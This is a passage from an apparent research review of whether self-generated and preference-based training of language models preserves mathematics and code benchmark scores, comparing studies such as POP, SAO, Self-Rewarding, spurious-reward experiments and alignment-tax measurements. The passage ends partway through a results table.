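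| General instructions | 90.2 | 76.4 | 11.8 | 9.8 |

The instruction-tuned model is the better test of whether scores hold, because it had already learned how to set out an answer. Eight of its twelve scores fell after training, but none by more than 0.8 points. The largest rise, on AIME 2025 after training on general instructions, equals about half a problem out of 30.

If 10 percent of results change between the two versions of a model, as in the earlier examples, the largest loss consistent with the GSM8K scores is 1.9 points. All three trained versions would then pass a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. On MATH500, which has fewer questions, the version trained on creative writing could have lost as much as 3.1 points. Averaging four answers lowers these limits somewhat, but accounting for variation between training runs, which the published tables don't include, would raise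 them.

The training was also brief. After filtering, each dataset held 1,381 to 2,667 preference pairs, so one pass in batches of 16 means 86 to 167 updates. That leaves little opportunity for a model to lose mathematical ability, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer repeated the cycle for many rounds.

GPT-4.1-mini identified "Mathematical and Quantitative Reasoning" as one of the topics in the general instructions. This may be why training on those instructions produced the highest MATH500 and AIME 2025 scores for both models.

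### Answer format and the base model

The base model improved on all four mathematics benchmarks whichever subject it trained on. After training on the health data, its average over all ten benchmarks rose from 34.71 to 37.34, while the instruction-tuned model's average fell from 43.17 to 42.88. More than half of the base model's gain came from MMLU-Pro, where its score rose from 30.10 to 44.75 percent. Its average on the other nine benchmarks rose only from 35.2 to 36.5.

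Training on 1,381 health questions raised the base model's MMLU-Pro score by almost 15 points, probably because the model had often given answers that the grading program couldn't read, and training made this less common. New knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since the score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions much closer to the training data, rose by only 0.9 points. Plain SFT on the model's own reference answers raised MMLU-Pro nearly as far, to 43.78 percent, while slightly lowering GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond. The instruction-tuned model, which could already answer exam questions, stayed within 0.2 points of its original MMLU-Pro score in all three runs.

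MedMCQA is also multiple-choice, which weakens this explanation. The format problem would have to be specific to how MMLU-Pro's answers are written or read. Counting the unreadable answers before and after training would show whether the explanation is right, as would giving the base model a few worked examples before testing it.

Format may also account for much of the base model's gain in mathematics. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own reference answers to the creative-writing prompts, without preference pairs. Its GSM8K score rose from 78.8 to 81.3 percent and its MATH500 score from 61.2 to 64.1, both higher than POP's scores with the same prompts. Stories contain little arithmetic, so the model more likely learned to finish an answer cleanly than to solve harder problems.

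The least reassuring results are on GPQA-Diamond. After preference training on the health data, the instruction-tuned model fell from 36.36 to 33.84 percent, but that is only five questions out of 198, too few to mean much. The score also fell by six questions after continued pre-training on the same documents and by five after SFT, so there is no sign that preference training caused the drop.

The base model answered 12 fewer questions correctly after training on general instructions. Its score fell from 33.84 to 27.78 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. By Wang's rule of thumb for two models that answer each question once, the fall is about 1.8 standard errors, and one such fall in six runs could easily be chance. Still, it fits poorly with the paper's summary that "we see no performance drop on OOD [out-of-distribution] benchmarks".

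### Self-Alignment Optimization: a loss inside a stable average

Yin and colleagues trained each model on far more data, 60,000 examples, and tested it on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The average score rose only from 74.28 to 74.41 for Gemma-2-9B-it and from 68.19 to 68.20 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on GSM8K, the only mathematics test among the six, changed more than the averages. The table also includes two models that other researchers had trained with the same algorithm, SimPO, on UltraFeedback prompts with outside preference labels.

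| GSM8K score | Before training | After SAO | After SimPO on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 82.34 | 80.29 | 81.96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.66 | 76.72 | 55.65 |

Gemma's GSM8K score fell by 2.05 points, or 27 of 1,319 questions. If 10 percent of the answers changed between right and wrong, the loss is 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably real, and it could be as large as 3.5 points. A gain of 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, more than offsets the loss in the average across tests. Yin and colleagues call Gemma's performance on GSM8K and the other tests that didn't improve "comparable". Poor formatting is a less likely cause of Gemma's loss than it was for POP's base model, because the GSM8K prompts included five worked examples.

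Llama gained 1.06 points and, on the same assumption, would pass a non-inferiority test even with a one-point margin. The same method therefore seems to have made one model worse at mathematics but not the other.

Yin and colleagues argue that self-generated data suits a model's existing abilities better than externally labeled data, and so does less damage to its other skills. Llama's results fit this, since the version trained on UltraFeedback lost 20 points on GSM8K. Gemma's results don't fit, because its UltraFeedback version lost only 0.38 points, less than a fifth of the loss with self-generated data. The Gemma UltraFeedback version's lower overall average came mostly from a 15-point fall on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the two groups of researchers may have used different training settings as well as different data.

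In a separate experiment with Gemma, a second round of self-training raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 74 to 86 percent. The GSM8K scores come from models trained for a single round, so they can't show whether the loss grows with a second.

### Results from 2024

Yuan and colleagues published mathematics scores after each round of Self-Rewarding, though the work is now mainly of historical interest because it used Llama 2 70B and took its prompts from another model. The last column below gives GPT-4's grades, out of 10, for the mathematics, code and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions.

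| Stage of training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.8 | 57.4 | 25.3 | – |
| SFT on human-written examples | 50.7 | 56.0 | 34.4 | 3.93 |
| SFT on those and judging examples | 60.3 | 57.5 | 35.5 | 3.83 |
| First round of DPO | 59.3 | 54.5 | 33.1 | 4.05 |
| Second round of DPO | 57.7 | 53.1 | 31.9 | 4.17 |

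Yuan and colleagues began self-training from the second SFT model in the table, and GSM8K scores fell in both rounds, by 2.6 points in total. Scores on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and Natural Questions (factual questions) also fell both times, while scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed level. Yuan and colleagues had expected level or falling scores because their training prompts followed the style of Open Assistant and had little to do with these tests. They concluded that the models had not lost ability on such benchmarks. The final GSM8K score is slightly above the base model's, but that comparison includes the gain from supervised fine-tuning before self-training began.

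The choice of baseline can reverse the result. The final model scored seven points higher on GSM8K than the model trained only on human-written examples, but that gain came entirely from adding the judging examples, before the model had trained on any of its own preferences. The written justifications in those examples may have given the model practice in reasoning before it answered.

GPT-4's MT-Bench grades rose in both rounds, while the share of correct GSM8K answers fell. The two tests use different questions, so the results could both be right. But the model's answers had also become much longer, and GPT-4 may have rewarded length, which doesn't affect scoring against an answer key. The MT-Bench grades are also the paper's only evidence about code, and GPT-4 assigned them by reading the answers.

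*Magpie*'s results are less direct evidence, because a chat model wrote the data and a base model trained on it. The GSM8K scores that Xu and colleagues reported, described earlier, show that a general mix of model-written prompts can leave mathematical skill underdeveloped. But testing whether such data damages a skill requires a model that already had the skill before training on the data.

### Why SCOPE's factual gains are not evidence about mathematics

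Kwan and colleagues trained SCOPE only on open-ended tasks and then tested it on seven sets of short factual questions. These questions have definite answers, but GPT-5-mini, not an exact-match program, graded the responses.

| Average on short factual questions | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE, round 1 | SCOPE, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 59.7 |
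| Qwen3-8B | 54.0 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.0 | 48.6 | 42.9 | 49.2 |

These large gains show that open-ended training can help with questions outside its target. But the models could search Wikipedia up to five times per question, and SCOPE had trained them to search. Training on curated prompts, which also involved searching, produced most of the same improvement.

Kwan and colleagues also tested separately how better searching and better answering affected Qwen3-8B's scores. They replaced either the first-round model's searches or its final answers with those of the third-round model. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from more than one article, better searches added 3.6 points and better answers added 0.9. On Natural Questions, where one simple search is often enough, better searches added 0.6 points and better answers added 2.7. SCOPE therefore improved the model's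 use of the evidence it found as well as its searches.

Neither skill helps much with the problem about Beth's cookies, because the question contains every fact needed and a wrong answer comes from a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic. A model could get better at finding a date in an article while getting worse at algebra, and none of SCOPE's 15 benchmarks would detect the decline. Mathematics scores would have been especially informative for the version without a length penalty, in which Qwen3-8B's hidden reasoning became shorter as its answers grew longer.

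*CoT-Self-Instruct* also does not report mathematics or code scores for its instruction-following models. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues report a rise on MATH500 from 67.4 to 86.7 percent, but for a separate model trained on 10,000 synthetic questions with checkable answers. Because that model was trained on mathematics, its result does not show whether scores hold after training on open-ended data.

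*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. It introduces SpyRL, a self-play method that turns an open-ended task into a game resembling *Who Is the Spy?*, in which players try to identify the one among them with different information. The program fixes a hidden fact in advance and uses it as an answer key, so it can check the reward exactly. The paper reports consistent gains in mathematical reasoning and improvements on two open-ended tasks. These gains may not carry over to POP or SCOPE, whose rewards come from a judge that can be wrong.

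### The missing tests of code

POP's ten benchmarks, the six that Yin and colleagues used, and the nine standard benchmarks in the Self-Rewarding paper include no tests of code. Mathematics scores are a poor substitute for code scores because a model that has become chattier can still end a word problem with the right number, while a stray sentence in the middle of a program will usually stop it from running.

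The gap partly reflects what researchers have chosen to study. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed self-play research and found that it concentrated on verifiable domains and underexplored open-ended tasks. When a model trains on programming problems, a code benchmark measures the skill being trained, not a side effect of training on something else.

Other recent research on open-ended tasks does include code. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, to check whether training for emotional support harms unrelated skills. Studies of self-generated data need the same check. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tests Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics and on BigCodeBench-Hard, a programming benchmark, but its method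 leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its results can't show whether training harms these skills.

One code benchmark wouldn't be enough to show that coding ability holds, either. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a self-training method may improve HumanEval scores while generating steadily narrower tasks. A model could then still write short functions well but have become worse at other kinds of programming.

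### Changes in mathematics and code

The changes below are in percentage points. POP's ranges cover its three training subjects, and the Self-Rewarding figure covers two rounds of DPO.

| Study | Source of the training data | Model | Change in mathematics | Change in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP (2026) | Model's own prompts, answers and labels, based on human-written documents | Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K +1.2 to +4.5, MATH500 +1.1 to +3.1 | Not tested |
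| POP (2026) | Same method | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K −0.5 to −0.1, MATH500 −0.8 to +0.8 | Not tested |
| SAO (2025) | Model's own prompts, answers and labels, with outside personas | Gemma-2-9B-it | GSM8K −2.1 | Not tested separately |
| SAO (2025) | Same method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K +1.1 | Not tested separately |
| Self-Rewarding (2024) | Model's own answers and labels, with another model's prompts | Llama 2 70B after SFT | GSM8K −2.6 | GPT-4's grades only |
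| SCOPE (2026) | Model's own tasks, answers and labels, based on Wikipedia | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3-7B | Not tested | Not tested |
| CoT-Self-Instruct (2025) | Synthetic prompts and the model's own answers, with an outside reward model's labels | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Not tested | Not tested |

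## Can training on open-ended prompts improve mathematics and code?

Training on open-ended prompts can improve mathematics and code, at least when it starts from a base model. Yin, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on everyday chat prompts, using a reward model to score its answers. The trained model's scores in mathematics and code rose about as much as they did after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics problems. When instruction-tuned models were trained on chat, some gained a few points in mathematics, but one lost 12. This contrast suggests that much of the base model's gain came from skills it already had.

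### Changing only the prompts and the reward

RLVR and training with a reward model usually differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so a plain comparison can't show which of the two matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues therefore varied only these two things, using PPO on 5,000 prompts in every run. The prompts came from three sources:

- **Mathematics:** competition problems from the training part of the MATH collection.
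- **Multi-domain:** questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering.
- **Chat:** requests drawn at random from UltraFeedback, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

The reward came from a verifier or from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that was not given reference answers. Some runs used half verifiable prompts and half chat prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are length-controlled.

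| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Multi-domain, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 |
| Multi-domain, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 |
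| Multi-domain with verifier, chat with reward model | 77.6 | 11.4 | 81.1 | 61.9 | 43.6 |
| Mathematics with verifier, chat with reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 59.6 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics and chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |

All eight runs improved on the base model in mathematics and code by similar amounts. On MATH500, the chat run solved three fewer problems than the run trained with RLVR on mathematics, a smaller difference than between two runs of the same recipe with different seeds. Only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. About a quarter were about technology and computing, but practice with code can't be the main reason for the HumanEval gain, because training on the mathematics problems, which included almost no programming, raised the score just as much.

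Scores on AIME and MBPP were still higher with the verifier. The AIME difference was 2.6 points, or about two problems out of 90. The MBPP difference was 19 problems out of 399, and MBPP scores also fell when the reward model replaced the verifier on the mathematics and multi-domain prompts. But the MBPP difference may not be stable. The chat run scored 61.1 percent on MBPP after ten passes through its data and 56.4 percent after 15, and a chat run with a smaller reward model finished at 61.4 percent.

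Scores on open-ended tasks depended much more on the training. Models trained with a verifier scored 35 or below on AlpacaEval 2, and another model, trained with a verifier on 230,000 multi-domain questions, scored 30.3. When training used the reward model instead, the score rose as the prompts became more open-ended. Under the second judge described earlier, the chat run's lead over the verifier runs was smaller but still clear.

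In these runs, the policy wrote its own answers, but the prompts came from an existing collection and the reward model was trained on human preferences. The experiment therefore isolates transfer from one kind of task to another and doesn't test self-generated prompts or labels. Training might transfer less when a model writes its own prompts and grades its own answers, because its labels are often less accurate.

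### How much of the gain is better reasoning?

The chat-trained model answered 38 more MATH500 problems correctly than the base model. It made 33 fewer reasoning errors and five fewer format errors, so the researchers conclude that the gain reflects better reasoning. However, they also counted responses that repeated the same text or merely restated the problem as reasoning errors. A base model often produces such responses because it hasn't learned to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 percent of the base model's responses ran into the token limit, compared with 1.4 percent after chat training. Some of the 33 fewer reasoning errors may therefore come from the model learning to stop, but the published breakdown doesn't separate these cases.

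Format probably explains more of the gain in code than in mathematics. The base model scored 58.5 percent on HumanEval. After a single pass through the data, separate runs scored 7.3 percent with RLVR on mathematics, 20.1 percent with chat training, and 73.2 percent with training on mathematics using the reward model. After five passes, all three scores were near 80 percent. The models are unlikely to have lost and regained the ability to write Python in that time, and Yin, Fu and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each model learned the response format. They didn't sort the code errors as they did the mathematics errors, so how much programming ability itself improved is unknown.

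The mathematics gain also came early. One pass of chat training, or four batches of prompts, raised MATH500 to 77.2, about three quarters of the full gain, while AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 4.3 to 7.9. In another experiment, 1,000 chat prompts were enough to reach 76.4 on MATH500 and 83.5 on HumanEval, while AlpacaEval 2 kept improving with more prompts and more training. Such quick improvement suggests that chat training drew out existing mathematical ability more than it taught new mathematics.

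### A larger model, a Llama model and the order of training

Yin, Fu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose the instruction-tuned Llama because the base version doesn't follow instructions reliably.

| Model and training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base before training | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.9 | 43.1 | 14.2 |
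| Mathematics, verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 35.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 90.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before training | 43.6 | 2.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 20.8 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 23.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 35.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model shows the same pattern, except that chat training gives the highest AIME score. Before training, it scored far below the smaller model's 58.5 on HumanEval, further evidence that these starting scores understate what a base model can do.

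The Llama model gained much less. Chat training added 3.6 points on MATH500, 1.8 on HumanEval and almost nothing on MBPP. RLVR on mathematics also added little except on MBPP, so the small gains aren't specific to chat training.

The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in two stages. Training on mathematics with the verifier and then on chat with the reward model gave scores of 83.2 on MATH500, 14.7 on AIME and 84.8 on HumanEval. The reverse order gave 80.4, 13.2 and 80.5. On AlpacaEval 2, these two runs scored 48.8 and 52.2, below the 61.2 from chat alone, although all three runs scored about 80 on Arena-Hard. The two-stage runs had twice as much training as the single-stage runs, which may account for some of their lead in mathematics. But the chat stage didn't undo the gains from the mathematics stage.

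### Two explanations for the transfer

One explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to good reasoning. People usually prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so a reward model trained on their choices may pick up some signs of correctness. Yin, Fu and colleagues suggest this because the reward model did almost as well as the verifier on the same mathematics problems. Reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters worked about as well as the standard 8-billion-parameter one, but all three were trained on the same preference data.

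The other explanation is that almost any reinforcement learning can bring out skills that a base model learned in pre-training but uses inconsistently. If so, even a reward unrelated to correctness might raise mathematics scores.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, varying only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH500 before training.

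| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Much of this gain seems to come from a habit that Shao, Li and colleagues call code reasoning. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65 percent of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. These solutions were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with Python to more than 90 percent. The researchers also got much of the gain without training, by making every solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python",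 which raised accuracy to 64.4 percent. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

Under GRPO, random rewards should strengthen and weaken a habit equally. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the net strengthening to clipping, which typically limits a token's new probability to 1.2 times the old one. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this favors what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and results varied widely with the random seed.

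### Disagreement about random rewards

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this account. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's choices more predictable, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao, Li and colleagues found that such rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. Chen, Li and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

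Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 models saw common benchmarks during pre-training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards leads the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of working them out. The results of Shao, Li and colleagues on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, also fit with memorization. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

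*Checking the Checkers* concludes that the question is still open, because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, since a model could have memorized some problems and have a useful habit that training strengthens.

These findings make it plausible that the base models' gains from chat training needed little information from the reward model. They don't prove it, because Qwen3 is a different family from Qwen2.5-Math and Yin, Fu and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO. Memorized answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since chat training also improved first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2026, an exam held after Qwen3's release. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the same chat prompts with random rewards would test whether the gains depended on the reward model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs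 as a control, but Yin, Fu and colleagues didn't include one.

### Why a trained model is a different case

A base model may be able to solve a problem but still be marked wrong because it rambles, repeats itself or leaves out the final answer. Post-training normally fixes most of these faults. After that, further gains require solving problems that are difficult for the model, and training could also damage more of its existing ability. Shao, Li and colleagues found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning barely improved with nearly all of the rewards they tested, including correct ones. Similarly, POP improved the base model but barely changed the instruction-tuned one.

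Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained models on about 7,500 real user prompts with GRPO and a reward model. Some models wrote a plan before answering, and others answered directly. All the models in the table first went through SFT on 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model.

| MATH500 score | Original model | After SFT | After chat training |
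|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, direct answers | 45.2 | 28.8 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a plan | 45.2 | 40.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, direct answers | 74.6 | 54.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a plan | 74.6 | 62.6 | 65.0 |

Bhaskar and colleagues write that their method preserves or improves MATH500 performance, which is true relative to the models after SFT. But Qwen still scored nine to ten points below the original model, because chat training recovered only part of the performance lost during SFT. Anyone who wants to improve an existing assistant would care more about the comparison with the original.

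The starting model also affected how much chat training helped with mathematics in another experiment. Bhaskar and colleagues took two versions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model after SFT and trained each on chat, on mathematics, or on an equal mixture. The version that answered directly started at 13.0 percent on MATH500 and reached 18.8 percent with chat and 21.5 percent with mathematics, so the gain from chat was about two thirds of the gain from mathematics. The version that planned first started at 18.8 percent and reached 19.4 percent with chat and 24.7 percent with mathematics. Here the gain from chat was only a tenth of the gain from mathematics, perhaps because SFT had already taught the model to reason step by step.

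Transfer from mathematics to open-ended prompts also disappeared. Training on mathematics alone slightly lowered both versions' AlpacaEval 2 scores, whereas with Qwen3-4B-Base it had raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9. SFT had already taught the Llama models how to answer a user, so mathematics training could not raise their scores by teaching them this.

Bhaskar and colleagues also provide some evidence that a better reward model doesn't always teach correctness. When they replaced their reward model with a newer one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, the planning model's chat scores improved. But it scored 47.7 percent on MMLU-Redux, a corrected test of general knowledge, compared with 61.7 percent with the older reward model and 61.1 percent before chat training. They didn't report mathematics scores for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the reward model helps with reasoning.

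### When chat training lowers mathematics scores

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a clear loss. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO, without SFT first. They used WildChat prompts and the reward model Athene-RM-8B for chat, and competition-style problems and a verifier for mathematics. AMC23 is a set of problems from an American high-school contest.

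| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 |
| Chat and mathematics together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 |

With Lanchantin and colleagues' recipe, chat training after a mathematics stage lowered the model's MATH500 score by 12.4 points, leaving it worse at mathematics than before either stage. The same order had produced the best MATH500 score with Qwen3-4B-Base.

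The difference between base and instruction-tuned models can't fully explain this disagreement, because Bhaskar and colleagues also started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their version without a plan rose to 50.6 on MATH500. The two groups used different algorithms and reward models. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran their chat training for up to 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts, while Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 120 steps on about 7,500. The longer training may have caused the loss, but neither group varied these factors in a way that would identify the cause. Lanchantin and colleagues also didn't classify the wrong answers by type of error, so part of the loss could be due to formatting.

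Training on both kinds of prompt together worked in all three studies, but chat quality fell in two of them. Lanchantin and colleagues kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and slightly improved on chat training alone. They suggest that the verifier helped because AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard include some questions about mathematics and code. With equal shares of chat and mathematics, Bhaskar and colleagues' planning model scored 24.0 on MATH500, close to the 24.7 from mathematics alone, but 39.0 on AlpacaEval 2, down from 52.3 with chat alone. In the third study, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2 when the verifier was used on the mathematics half, compared with 79.2 and 61.2 from chat alone.

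Only Yin, Fu and colleagues tested code, so the evidence that chat training can improve programming comes from one recipe. The recipe's large gains were on two Qwen base models whose scores were sensitive to format.

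## When does preference training damage mathematics and code, and what prevents it?

Preference training seems most likely to damage mathematics and code when it pushes a model toward text it would not have written itself, or trains it for a long time on pairs that differ mainly in length or style. In one experiment, training a base model to imitate another model's conversations lowered its MATH500 score by 25 points. Several remedies have worked on particular models, but most of the evidence comes from human or outside preference data, so applying it to self-generated pairs is an extrapolation.

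### The alignment tax before 2026

An alignment tax is a loss of general ability caused by training a model on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports this problem in InstructGPT. Preference training made GPT-3 worse at some academic language tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, OpenAI mixed a little of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement-learning stage and trained the model to predict that text, as in pretraining. This worked better than a stronger KL penalty, and the trained model did better than GPT-3 on several tests.

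Drops in mathematics scores became a concern with *SimPO* (2024), which removes DPO's reference model. This saves memory, but nothing in the loss function then keeps the policy close to its starting point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped 20 points on GSM8K after SimPO training on UltraFeedback. The algorithm alone can't explain this drop, because the same model gained a point when Self-Alignment Optimization used SimPO on self-generated data.

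*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tries to limit the damage by giving less weight to preference pairs whose ranking a small change in the model could reverse. In tests on Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Base, reasoning scores tended to stay higher than with training that used no reference model, and the models still improved at following instructions.

### Losses measured in 2026

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of replies. The dataset has two parts, one on helpfulness with 43,835 training pairs and one on harmlessness with 42,537. Each run made three passes through one part.

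| Model and training data | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, helpfulness | 84.9 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmlessness | 84.9 | 76.6 | 66.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, helpfulness | 84.1 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmlessness | 84.1 | 80.7 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Llama lost more than eight points on GSM8K in each run, or over 100 questions, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Qwen lost much less from the same data. The HumanEval losses were six to nine problems out of 164, so any one of them could be noise, but three of the four runs scored lower and none scored higher.

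The damage can also vary widely between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 synthetic preference pairs about company filings. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred answer was a detailed analysis of around 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shorter version without the numbers and dates. In the rest, the two answers called different software tools, one of which was wrong. The loss was a length-normalized form of DPO with an added SFT term. Yuan trained the model with eight random seeds and set a margin of five points before running six of them.

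| Task (160 questions each) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 |
| Write a tool call in JSON, a structured text format | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 |

Only the extraction task passed the equivalence test. On the sorting task, final accuracy ranged from 49 to 77 percent across seeds. The model had to reply with only a category label, but partway through training it often invented labels, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These format errors peaked at 20 percent of replies and then fell to 11 percent, while valid but wrong labels rose from 15 to 26 percent. The improvement in formatting late in training therefore hid a continuing decline in how well the model chose among the valid categories.

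Yuan tested neither mathematics nor code, and the training changed only 0.034 percent of the model's parameters. The result still matters for mathematics and code because an average over the three tasks would have shown a loss of 11 points and hidden the collapse of one of them. Measured accuracy also depended on the scoring rule. Midway through training, extraction accuracy was 62 percent under exact matching but 99 percent when the grader accepted "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

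Preferences about code don't reliably make programs more correct either. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) applied preference training to models that had already been fine-tuned. Correctness fell in 47.4 percent of cases, stayed about the same in 36.8 percent and rose in 15.8 percent. Training for qualities such as readability and coding style consistently improved those qualities, so a judge that scores style could give higher scores even as more programs fail their tests.

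Preference training can also improve mathematics. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, DPO raised the GSM8K score of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from 76.8 to between 77.5 and 80.8 percent, depending on the quality of the paired answers. The prompts came from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, and each score is an average of three runs. The model had been through SFT but not preference training, so it may have had more to gain than Kim and colleagues' finished assistants.

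### Imitating answers unlike the model's own

SFT raises the probability of every token in an example answer, including tokens the model would almost never choose. It pushes up a token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 0.01 is pushed about ten times as hard as one with a probability of 0.9. Answers in an unfamiliar style contain many improbable tokens, so training on them changes the model's weights more, including some it uses for mathematics.

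Yin, Fu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B-Base included two SFT runs, each with three passes through 5,000 examples. One run used chat examples from UltraChat, whose conversations were generated by other language models, and the other used worked mathematics solutions from OpenR1-Math. The last row shows their reinforcement-learning run on chat prompts, in which the model learned from its own answers.

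| Training | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | HumanEval | MBPP | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 26.5 |
| SFT on chat | 46.2 | 2.2 | 30.8 | 64.6 | 51.9 | 12.6 |
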